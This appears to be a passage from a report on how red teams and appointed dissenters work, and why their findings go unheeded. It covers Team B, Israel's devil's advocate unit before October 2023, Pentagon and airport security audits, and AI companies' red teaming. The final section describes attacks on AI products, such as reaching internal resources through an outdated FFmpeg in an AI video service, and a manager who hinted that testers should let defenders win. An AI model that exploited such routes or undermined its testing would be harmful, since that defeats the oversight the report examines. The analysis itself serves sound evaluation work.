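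The agencies made their own mistakes, such as sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Pipes recalled, in a passage quoted by the conservative blog Power Line, that Team A came out of one meeting "badly mauled". The committee also thought that officials had supervised Pipes's panel too loosely. Someone then leaked a one-sided account of the exercise to the press, and the committee could not establish who.

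It is unclear how much the panel changed the 1976 estimate. The *New York Times* reported that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", a claim the committee called incorrect. In a letter sent out with the estimate, the CIA denied that pressure from Team B had shaped it, but still called the experiment worthwhile. Senator Gary Hart disagreed, and in his separate views called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies' process already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department.

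The two technical panels fared better. The committee described real give-and-take between them and the agencies, and called their contribution clearly constructive. This was probably because their questions were narrower and both sides could check the same calculations. That did not guarantee a correct answer. The accuracy panel argued that Soviet missiles might be more precise than the agencies allowed, but the CIA later lowered its estimate of the accuracy of one of the main missiles, the SS-19, according to press reports in 1985.

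### Choosing testers for what they already believe

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members. He argued that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962, he said, might have recruited people who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative, and proposed judging each side by how well it had predicted events.

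Moynihan's argument justifies hiring advocates, because committed critics will probably search harder for weaknesses in an estimate than a balanced committee would. But it depends on someone else judging between the advocates and the agencies, and the experiment had no such judge. The board that proposed the experiment had already decided that the estimates were too low, and it helped choose panelists who would argue this. Pipes's panel was independent of the CIA, but its members' views largely settled its conclusion in advance.

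Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a president thinks it 50% likely that the estimates are too low. An open-minded panel would report that they are too low 80% of the time if this is true, and 20% of the time if it is false. Its report would raise the president's probability to 80%. A panel chosen for believing that the estimates are too low might say so 95% of the time if they are, and 90% of the time if they are not. By Bayes' rule, its report should raise the probability only to

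0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90), or about 51%.

If the second panel unexpectedly found the estimates sound, the probability would drop to 33%. A hand-picked panel's verdict is therefore informative mainly when it contradicts its members' known views. Otherwise, the panel is useful for the evidence and arguments it supplies, which readers can weigh separately from the verdict. An AI company faces the same problem if it hires evaluators already known to believe that its models are harmless, or that they are dangerous.

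The Senate committee proposed keeping outside critiques but using "broadly representative" groups and supervising them more strictly. Wallop wanted rival teams, each making the best case the evidence allowed. He also objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate, a question the committee had expressly set aside. His objection is a good one, although in 1978 much of the evidence needed to judge accuracy was still in Soviet files.

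### Israel's permanent dissenters

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked in October 1973, even though Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had ample evidence of their preparations. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes how Aman's leaders explained the evidence away. They held to a "conception" that Egypt would not go to war without enough air cover, and could not imagine that President Sadat might go to war to force a negotiation, without expecting to win.

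The Agranat Commission investigated the failure and recommended a devil's advocate function. Aman set up a unit known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, described its work in a 2007 paper, *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. The unit criticised the directorate's analyses and wrote papers on drastic changes that nobody else expected. Its memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers, so analysts whose work it criticised could not block them.

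Kuperwasser wrote that experienced and respected officers staffed the devil's advocate unit. By 2023 it had shrunk to one civilian employee of the military and a few reservists, according to Israeli press reports that Hanauer and Connell cite. Hanauer and Connell consider this too few people to test assessments of the many threats Israel faces.

### The warnings of September 2023

Aman failed to warn of the October attack, and its commander, Major General Aharon Haliva, accepted full responsibility ten days later. The devil's advocate unit's warnings are less firmly documented. The public account comes mainly from a letter that the unit's head wrote on 3 December 2023. Israel's Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarised the channel's broadcast.

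In the letter, the officer recalled challenging the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, which he said were "widely distributed" among military and political decision-makers. He also made the case in a speech at the intelligence branch's yearly assessment meeting on 26 September, and at a weekly discussion that Aman's commander attended on 27 September, ten days before the attack.

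Channel 12 quoted his later description of the notes rather than the notes themselves, so it is hard to tell how specific they were. He said he had predicted that Hamas would "soon launch a confrontation" because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, showed signs of recovery. The quoted passages contain no date and no forecast of a mass invasion. According to a Channel 12 headline cited by Hanauer and Connell, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than what happened.

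The quoted passages also leave out the strongest evidence Israel had. Aman had obtained a Hamas plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", to overrun the army's Gaza Division and attack nearby communities. According to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, an April 2026 news report on testimony to a military inquiry, Aman had an outline in 2018 and a detailed version by May 2022. Most senior officers took it as a guide for building up Hamas's forces rather than a plan Hamas intended to carry out soon. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, has said he did not know of it until late October 2023, although he had once headed military intelligence. It is unclear whether the devil's advocate knew of the plan. If he did not, he could make an argument about Hamas's motives but could not show that Hamas was preparing to act on them.

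Other people had such evidence and believed it. A sergeant known as "V." in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior officers that Hamas was training to carry out the plan. A lieutenant colonel answered, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers watching the border reported men with maps examining the fence. A senior commander threatened one of these soldiers with court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

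Southern Command had meanwhile started separate red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas, including whether Hamas was deterred. ynet reports that they delivered conclusions at the end of September that largely agreed with the prevailing view. They were to submit more in November. An Israeli general could therefore have read that week one appointed challenger who thought Hamas was about to fight and several who thought it was not. The red teams' agreement may have done harm, because it made the prevailing view look as if it had been properly tested.

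The final request for dissent came on the morning of the attack, about three hours before it began. Halevi's staff woke him at about 3:30 after signs of unusual activity in Gaza, and he ordered Aman to re-examine its information on the assumption that the prevailing view might be wrong. Hanauer and Connell, writing before the red teams were reported, called this the first known request by a senior leader for alternative analysis on Gaza.

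### A right to be heard and a duty to answer

Israel's devil's advocate unit had only partial authority. It could reach people able to act, but nobody who disagreed with it had to explain why. Hanauer and Connell write that its warnings went unheeded, and neither their paper nor The Times of Israel reports a reply to them.

The Institute of National Security's *Shattering the Echo Chamber* (2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes closing this gap by requiring decision-makers to attend a briefing after each major red-team exercise and then either change course or give a clear reason for refusing. The paper lists the October attack among the failures that "empowered red teams" could have helped with, but does not mention the unit Israel already had. That unit is important evidence for judging the proposal, because it had the standing and direct access to leaders that the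 paper recommends and still made no difference.

A requirement to answer the note in writing might have helped. To explain why Hamas still seemed deterred, Halevi's staff would have had to collect the evidence on both sides, and someone might have brought him the Jericho Wall plan. But a confident staff officer could also have cited the red teams' conclusions and dismissed the note in a paragraph. Hanauer and Connell doubt that leaders so attached to their view would have listened to a larger unit, and a required reply might not have changed their minds either. It would at least have recorded who rejected the warning and why.

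The leaders may also have had reason to discount the unit, because its job was to argue the opposite of whatever Aman believed. Its disagreement was therefore as predictable as Team B's pessimism. Judging the September warnings fairly would require knowing how often the unit had raised false alarms, and no such count is public.

Later inquiries have focused more on Aman as a whole than on this unit. In findings published in early 2025, the military acknowledged serious mistakes before the attack, Krämer (2025) reported in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*. In November 2025 a committee under retired Major General Sami Turgeman concluded that Israel had held information that "could and should have led to an alert", as Lappin reports in *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*. The committee recommended making early warning the top priority in reforming the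 directorate, according to Israel National News. Another retired general, Roni Numa, leads the inquiry into the Jericho Wall plan. In July 2026 he said the inquiry was still unfinished and, in remarks carried by Israel National News, that the military had failed to understand plans "placed at our doorstep".

None of these inquiries has a mandate to judge the politicians who, by the unit head's account, also received his notes. A state commission might have that mandate. On 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament gave initial approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill to create one, but The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) notes that the bill needs three more readings.

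Two Israeli specialists have offered explanations in a military publication. In *Between Two Failures*, a Hebrew article comparing 1973 with 2023, Bar-Joseph finds that the research system's mechanisms for control and doubt failed both times. He thinks that poor intelligence collection also contributed heavily in 2023. Kuperwasser, in a Hebrew article on the "perfect storm" behind the failure, blames how Aman interpreted information it already had. He wants to rethink how it forms assessments, staffs its research teams and reviews their work. Both accounts suggest that a separate devil's advocate unit does little good when an organisation's other analysts no longer question their assessments.

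### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have tested whether appointed dissent works. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled laboratory experiments that compared ways of advising a decision-maker. In a typical study, some participants received an expert's recommendation on a business problem, and others received the same recommendation with a critique of its assumptions. A third method, dialectical inquiry, added a complete counter-plan. Participants who received the critique made better decisions on average than those who received only the recommendation. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear.

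Two 2001 papers by the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* and *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, compared people assigned to argue a minority view with people who argued it because they believed it. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned view, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know the advocate's opinion. Sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking than any of these advocates. Role-played dissent could also backfire by prompting listeners to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

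These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared an assigned critique with no critique, while Nemeth and her colleagues compared it with real disagreement. Together, the findings suggest that appointing a critic is better than having none, and that protecting people who already disagree may be better still. Nemeth's result is also a point in favour of Team B, whose members certainly believed what they argued.

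Unlike intelligence analysts, members of laboratory groups are usually strangers who meet once, have no careers at stake and have not spent years defending the view under attack. Everyone in the group hears the dissenter, whereas in an agency the dissenter's memo is one of hundreds. Experimenters can also score the answers soon afterwards. An agency's devil's advocate must dissent for years, mostly about dangers that do not materialise, and a short experiment cannot measure how quickly the audience stops listening.

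A RAND study that Hanauer and Connell cite found that American intelligence reports written with structured techniques, a family of methods that includes devil's advocacy, covered a wider range of possible outcomes than other reports did. This breadth is useful, but it is not the same as accuracy, and it does not ensure that anyone acts on the less expected possibilities.

Sincere warnings also failed in Israel. Some came from Sergeant V. and the border soldiers, who had no standing with the officers who dismissed them. Some of them had better evidence than the official devil's advocate, who had that standing but dissented as part of his job.

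## Findings left unfixed: Pentagon cyber teams and airport checkpoint tests

Unlike Israel's devil's advocate, a red team that takes over a weapon system or gets a fake bomb past airport screeners can prove its point. Yet US government audits describe known flaws remaining unfixed from one test to the next, sometimes for years, often because no one in particular was responsible for fixing them.

### Weapon systems that testers could take over

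The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports from the Pentagon's tests of selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. GAO also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices. It did not treat the nine offices as a representative sample. At the time, the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion to develop its major weapon systems.

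Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have stopped the system from doing its job. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults after installing commercial software. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A Pentagon test official told GAO that these times mean little, since a determined attacker could spend months or years breaking in.

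Operators often failed to notice the intruders. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks, and another stayed undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". In one test an alarm system correctly registered the attack, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. When testers rebooted another system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

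Some of these flaws were already known. One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities listed in an earlier assessment, and the team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system again. Programme officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that nobody had put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. These are individual cases, and GAO gives no overall repair rate. The tests took place late in development, when programmes could still make repairs before fielding the systems.

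In other ways, the tests understated the problem. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. With so little time, teams looked for the easiest way in rather than every way in. One team could not attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon system used, and another could not attack through classified networks. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and the tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total.

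Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure because they had installed security controls, including some officials whose systems nobody had tested. Others dismissed their test results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that real enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that extra information helps testers imitate a more capable attacker. An AI company could make the same complaint about evaluators with white-box access, and much the same reply would apply.

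### The inspector general's audits of 2012 and 2020

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) had already examined what happens after a red team leaves. For *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), its auditors reviewed assessments by four red teams, from the NSA, Army, Navy and Air Force. They then visited the organisations the teams had tested to see which weaknesses remained, and asked for each organisation's "plan of action and milestones", the document federal agencies use to track security weaknesses.

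The organisations had fixed or reduced 44 of 59 vulnerabilities, a far better rate than 1 in 20, but had failed to deal properly with the other 15. However, the auditors could not check everything. They watched the Navy's red team try to retest the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise* remotely while it was at sea, but the attempt failed because the testers needed to be on board.

The organisations did worse at tracking the red team's findings. None of the six could show that it had reported them as federal rules required. Three had no plan for dealing with them, including the NSA, which helps to certify the Pentagon's red teams. A fourth wrote its plan more than a year after the red team's assessment, and only after the auditors had visited.

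Some of the fault lay with the red teams. The Air Force team briefed the chief information officer of a military headquarters in Kansas but never wrote a report. The headquarters fixed only five of its ten vulnerabilities, and the staff responsible did not know about some of the others. When the auditors came, diagrams of a secret network were still on the unclassified shared drive where the red team had found them. At an air base in New Mexico, the team's commander left 14 of 28 findings out of the report because they seemed too minor. One of the 14 was about secret information stored on an unclassified network. The Navy's red team gave the USS *George H.W. Bush* ten recommendations but reported no findings specific to the ship.

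DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) reviewed the vulnerabilities from the first audit and newer ones that red teams had found during military exercises, weapons tests and assessments of individual agencies. The components, which are the Pentagon's services, commands and agencies, were still not consistently fixing the vulnerabilities red teams found or recording the unfixed ones in a plan. They also had not determined how each vulnerability affected their mission, set priorities for spending on repairs, or shared the findings with everyone who needed them.

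The public summary leaves out the totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department had improved on 44 out of 59. One hint is that U.S. Southern Command sent the auditors screenshots, policies and procedures as evidence of its work on 19 of 41 vulnerabilities.

The auditors found that nobody in the department was responsible for making sure that components acted on red-team findings, and no process held components to account. Red teams normally worked at the request of the organisation they tested. In 2012 the Army's team agreed not to release one of its reports to other parts of the department. A team working this way may have excellent access, but it has no authority beyond the organisation whose mistakes it found. The auditors recommended that the Secretary of Defense make one organisation responsible for reviewing red-team reports and ensuring that components set up processes to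 deal with them.

### What has changed since 2020

The DoD inspector general still lists four of the 14 recommendations from 2020 as open. One is for Southern Command to rank its unfixed vulnerabilities by risk, fix the serious ones immediately, and put any that it cannot fix into a plan approved by the command. The other three are for the Secretary of Defense to have someone determine how many red teams the department needs, what training they should have, and what tools they should use. The recommendation to make one organisation responsible for follow-through is no longer on the list, which suggests that the inspector general has accepted the department's response, but does not show that components now fix more of what red teams find.

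The Defense Department began using the name Department of War in 2025, so its inspector general's office is now also called DoW OIG. DoW OIG (2026) summarized 12 audits published since 2019, including the 2020 follow-up, and had verified that the department carried out 35 of their 41 recommendations on finding and patching vulnerabilities. In a broader count by DoD OIG, the department had done enough by August 2020 to close only 197 of 656 cybersecurity recommendations, and some of the open ones dated back to 2011. The two counts cover different sets of audits, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

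A department can also adopt a better procedure, as recommended, and still have the old problems. The inspector general's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (DoW OIG, 2026), published in May, followed up on assessments that Congress had ordered. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that all five installations the auditors visited lacked staff with enough cybersecurity expertise. Officials had ranked the vulnerabilities but left some unfixed. Most owners of the affected control systems had never heard about vulnerabilities they could have dealt with, much like the staff in Kansas 14 years earlier.

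Slow repairs have also become more dangerous. DoW OIG warns that attackers can now target a newly known weakness within hours instead of weeks. The headquarters in Kansas took ten months over a repair, far longer than attackers may now need. DoW OIG also cites an AI model that found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities during its developer's testing.

### The Federal Aviation Administration's red team

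The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created its red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Between four and eight agents travelled to airports in the United States and abroad and tried to get past security. At the time, airlines were responsible for screening passengers, and the FAA regulated them. The FAA's local offices ran their own tests, under rules meant to be fair to the industry, and placed fake bombs in uncluttered bags where an X-ray operator could easily see them. The red team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might.

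About a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the red team's leaders, filed a whistleblower complaint. In his testimony to the commission investigating the attacks, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), he said the team had breached security up to 90% of the time. When a local office reported that screeners caught 90% of test objects, he said, the red team would find that they caught about 10%. He accused FAA managers of suppressing these results. By his account, they told the team not to write up some findings or retest airports that had done especially badly, and eventually told it to warn local officials before a test.

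The Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, referred his allegations to the Department of Transportation, whose inspector general investigated. In a letter to the president, the Office of Special Counsel (2003) wrote that the investigation had confirmed "the crux" of the complaint, that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and thereby endangered the public. The team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, but headquarters did not track whether anyone corrected the problems. Headquarters sent airlines letters of correction and imposed fines, but it did not routinely share the letters with the local offices that were supposed to follow up. Managers did not regard retesting as part of the red team's job.

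The inspector general did not find that managers had deliberately covered anything up. Agents had been told to give advance notice, but the team's manager explained that this was because they kept arriving to test explosives-detection machines that were out of service. The failure rate rose slightly after the instruction. Dzakovic answered that screeners had scored 100% on the two trips for which he gave notice, and that most agents had ignored the instruction. If he was right about the other agents, the overall failure rate is weak evidence of how advance notice affected the results.

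Dzakovic also complained that nobody acted after the team got all 31 of its fake bombs past baggage screening in Frankfurt in 1996. The inspector general found that the FAA had expected poor results there and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better machines. A regional manager had used X-ray images of the test bags to train screeners, and the German authorities had agreed to add more layers of security. Nobody told the red team about any of this and, by Dzakovic's account, it never went back. Repeating the original test would have shown whether the training had worked.

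Both sides had an interest in their version. Dzakovic had spent years warning his superiors, and said he had taken the problem to the same inspector general's office before 2001 without result. The Special Counsel thought the dispute over motives mattered less than the outcome, which was the same either way. The official version may be more useful to anyone designing a red team, because it implies that managers could waste a decade of findings without intending to hide anything. The investigation did not try to establish whether better management would have prevented the hijackings.

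The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over airport security after the attacks. Its head promised a system to track its covert testers' recommendations. He also kept every former member of the red team out of the new testing programme, saying this would address the mismanagement. The Special Counsel objected that the investigation had blamed the team's managers, not its members. Dzakovic testified that his main job for most of 2002 had been menial work, such as punching holes in paper and assembling binders for new employees. Other testers could easily have concluded that persistence would hurt their careers.

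### Airport tests since 2015

Despite the promised tracking, GAO found in 2008 that TSA had no systematic way to ensure that officials considered its testers' recommendations or recorded why they accepted or rejected them.

In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security covertly tested airport checkpoints under realistic conditions and found failures in equipment, procedures and screeners' work. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), auditors watched 26 of TSA's own covert tests and examined how the agency used the results. Some findings had led to visible changes for passengers. In early 2016, GAO reports, TSA analysed several sets of covert test results, including the inspector general's, and tried out new screening procedures. Passengers had to take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags, which gave screeners a clearer X-ray image. Detection improved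 in the trial, and TSA adopted the procedures nationwide.

TSA's formal system for resolving vulnerabilities did less well. The agency set it up in 2015, partly because its Inspection office, which runs covert tests from headquarters, could not make other offices contribute to repairs. Inspection had submitted nine vulnerabilities by September 2018, and GAO found that repairs under the system had closed none of them. TSA had closed one, two years after its submission, because the office concerned had changed a policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Three of those had gone without an owner for four, five and seven months before TSA assigned them owners in September 2018, during GAO's review. GAO testified in June 2019 that repairs had still not closed any of the nine.

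Only three of the nine vulnerabilities directly concerned the screening of passengers and baggage, and TSA had put interim measures in place for some of them. Still, the system was meant to get known problems resolved, and it had made little progress after more than three years.

TSA then rewrote the rules, according to GAO. Each vulnerability must now have an executive sponsor, and an owner and a plan within 60 days. TSA reviews progress every quarter and refers missed milestones to a group that includes the agency's head. GAO has closed all nine recommendations in its report. It closed the two about deadlines and monitoring in 2019 based on the revised rules, when it was too early to know whether repairs would speed up.

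### Why repairs stall

When no one is assigned to fix a flaw, it can remain unfixed even if everyone does their job. TSA's three unassigned vulnerabilities are the clearest example. The same can happen when staff leave or change. One Army office in the 2012 audit had fixed only one of its three vulnerabilities, and the people responsible for tracking them had moved on. Changes in leadership helped delay one of TSA's repairs by more than two years.

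Without a deadline, managers can't tell whether a repair is late, and even a revised deadline makes someone explain the delay. TSA officials told GAO that the time needed for a repair varies with the complexity of the threat and the number of offices involved. GAO replied that managers could set a longer deadline for a difficult repair at the start and adjust it if necessary.

The people who must pay for a repair are often not those who would benefit from it. Before 2001, better screening would have cost the airlines money, while much of the benefit would have gone to passengers and people on the ground. TSA's Inspection office could identify a vulnerability but did not control the budgets of the offices that could fix it. In the 2012 audit, organisations cited lack of funds as one reason for leaving vulnerabilities unfixed.

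Secrecy keeps information about flaws from attackers, but it can also keep it from the people who make repairs. The FAA's local offices did not routinely see the letters sent to airlines, and the Air Force's control-system owners did not hear about the vulnerabilities in their own systems. Dzakovic argued more broadly that secrecy let the FAA maintain a façade of security without outside pressure to improve it. He was probably right about the pressure, but publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would also have helped attackers.

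Publishing counts is a reasonable compromise. GAO reported how many TSA vulnerabilities were open, and for how long, without describing them. The redacted version of the 2012 Pentagon audit gives the number fixed, while the public summary of the 2020 audit does not. An AI company could publish how many serious weaknesses testers found in its safeguards and how many it has fixed, without explaining how to exploit them.

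### What a working process contains

The federal rules described in the 2012 audit cover much of what is needed. A remediation plan must describe each weakness and its severity, name the party responsible, state the funding needed, set a completion date with milestones, and record progress. Bank regulators that require attack tests also require remediation plans. But a plan can become a formality, as it did for the office that wrote one only after the auditors had visited.

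The process also needs a formal way to accept remaining risk. TSA closes a vulnerability when a committee judges that the remaining risk is low enough for the agency to accept. This is sensible if the people making that judgement would be held accountable for an attack. But if the office that would pay for the repair can also declare the risk acceptable, it has a financial incentive to do so.

Finally, someone has to retest the fixes. Some organisations in the 2012 audit wrongly assumed that their staff had fixed a vulnerability, and only a visit revealed the mistake. Officials at the weapon programme that had corrected 1 flaw in 20 might have gone on believing they had a solution if a second team had not broken in. TSA's Inspection office sometimes retests a repair, but according to GAO it does so after the agency has closed the vulnerability. It would be safer to require a successful retest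 before closing it.

Retesting an ordinary software flaw can be as simple as running another automated scan to confirm that the patch worked. Retesting people is harder because screeners may improve after training and then slip back, so one good result is weak evidence of lasting improvement.

The retest also has to be as demanding as the original test. When TSA had airport staff and headquarters teams run the same checkpoint tests, the airport staff recorded higher detection rates. GAO suggested screeners might have recognised the local coordinator standing at the checkpoint. Dzakovic had described a similar but much larger gap between the FAA's local offices and its red team 20 years earlier. TSA eventually concluded that results from both groups were too unreliable for national analysis, and in March 2020 it introduced new tests with specially trained teams and standardised test items.

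### When it is right to leave a flaw alone

Some findings should remain unfixed. In a hypothetical case, a repair would cost $2 million on a system due to retire in a year, and there is a 1% chance of an attack in that time causing $50 million in damage. The expected loss is $500,000, so the repair is not worth its price. Red teams are paid to find problems, and the repairs seldom come out of their budget. An organisation that fixed everything they reported would waste money that it could spend on more serious risks.

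This objection applies to few of the cases here. The organisations in the 2012 audit said they had thought the flaw was already fixed, had not known about it, lacked money, could not find a solution or had trouble enforcing a rule. Some of those that cited a lack of money may have decided the repair was not worth it, but nobody had recorded such a decision. In 2020 the auditors found that components could hardly have weighed the risk against the cost of repair, because they had not assessed what the flaws meant for their missions. Some of the flaws in GAO's weapon tests, such as default passwords, would also have cost very little to fix.

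Judging repairs one at a time can mislead even a careful organisation. Suppose a system has five flaws, each of which independently gives an attacker a 50% chance of taking control. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Fixing one flaw lowers it only to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, so a manager who considers each repair separately might reject all five as nearly useless, even though fixing all five would remove the whole 97%. Whoever accepts the remaining risk therefore needs to see every open finding, including those that other offices have decided to leave unfixed.

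## Red teaming run by AI companies: in-house teams and public contests

Microsoft acknowledged in July 2026, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations. An in-house red team can start on a model long before outsiders see it, and can talk every day to the people who built it. But the team works for the company that wants to release the model. Some companies have also entered their models in public contests, where thousands of people each spend less than an hour attacking them.

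### Who can delay a release

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on when a model is safe enough to release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 left the decision to the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither policy let the testers block a release.

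*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry-wide comparison, found that companies keep discretion over the key decisions. Most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions, and some have weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

Testers can have authority without a veto. To check whether they do, outsiders would need to know how often the testers had recommended a delay and how the company responded, which they cannot learn from a policy written in advance.

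### Microsoft's AI red team

In 2023 Microsoft committed to putting all high-risk AI systems through "independent red teaming before deployment". Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, an analyst firm's summary of a company statement from that October, describes Microsoft's AI Red Team as independent of the teams that build products. Its members are still Microsoft employees, so the team is not independent of the company.

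Tori Westerhoff, a director of the team, explained its role on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. The team attacks products before they ship and gives examples of weak spots to the developers, who then fix them. She compared the team to an indicator light and the developers to mechanics. The host added that the team's work directly informs the company's most senior executives. That is a better reporting line than most of the Pentagon's cyber red teams had, although it doesn't guarantee that the executives will respond.

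In January 2025 the team published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. It reported that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and advised testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. In one example, an AI service for processing video used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. An attacker could have reached the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. A test of the AI model alone would have missed this weakness. The example partly answers the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that AI red teams examine models and neglect the systems around them.

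Microsoft's red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The red team probably attacked a small share of these, although one operation can cover several products and the 2025 operations count only partly overlaps with the review period. The team concentrates on new and high-impact technology, while product teams carry out their own risk assessments, so people closer to the product do much of the everyday testing.

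These figures measure how much red teaming was done, but not whether it led to repairs. Ten operations that each led to a repair would be worth more than 100 whose findings were not acted on. Microsoft's own researchers have also found "significant validity gaps" in commonly used red-teaming metrics, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about whether a system is safe.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers the company's most advanced models, gives more detail on what should happen after a bad result. Under the framework, staff screen these models with benchmarks during and after pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), after the later stages, and before deployment. If a model shows signs of dangerous abilities, staff assess it more deeply. They try to draw out its best performance, including by fine-tuning it, and rate its risk in each area as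 low, medium, high or critical. If any rating is high or critical, the company must add safeguards and test again until the rating falls to medium or low. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

On paper, a bad result would stop the release, so Microsoft's process is not ritual testing. It also requires a retest, which the TSA's process for airport vulnerabilities did not. But the thresholds are qualitative, and Microsoft applies them to its own models. Experts inside the company, separate from the model's developers, decide whether to involve outsiders. Some outside evaluators can send the model their own inputs, while others only review tests that Microsoft has already run. Such a review may catch a badly designed test, but it gives the evaluators little chance to find something Microsoft didn't look for.

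### The External Red Team Alliance

In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological weapons. In July 2026, it announced the External Red Team Alliance, which adds 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft said in the announcement that no single internal team could supply all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist expertise that testing now requires.

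The alliance has two parts. The laboratories receive unrestricted gifts, with no set deliverables, for research they have chosen themselves. Separately, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who will take part directly in red-team operations. At least two of the gifts were for $25,000. One went to a laboratory at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*) and the other to a group at NYU (2026). If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000.

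The lack of conditions protects the researchers' independence, and the sums are probably too small for a laboratory to depend on. But a gift alone does not entitle a laboratory to see an unreleased model or to get a reply when it reports a flaw. The specialists in the other half of the programme will presumably have better access but less freedom to choose their targets.

### What red teamers told interviewers

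Company documents describe how red teaming is meant to work. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do the work or are close to it. They recruited participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. The group included testers at technology companies, testers from outsourcing firms, engineers who did red teaming alongside other duties, a product manager and several university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The team ran two pilot interviews first, and the interviews that followed lasted 46 minutes on average.

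Eleven participants said that red teaming started only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, flaws in the basic design were expensive to fix, and managers did not welcome hearing about them. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

Another tester worked on weather-prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that supplied data to the AI system and generated false reports of disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion. When they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

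Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. These testers lacked the "top cover" that the Defense Science Board thought essential, and an intern is unlikely to persuade a director to postpone a launch.

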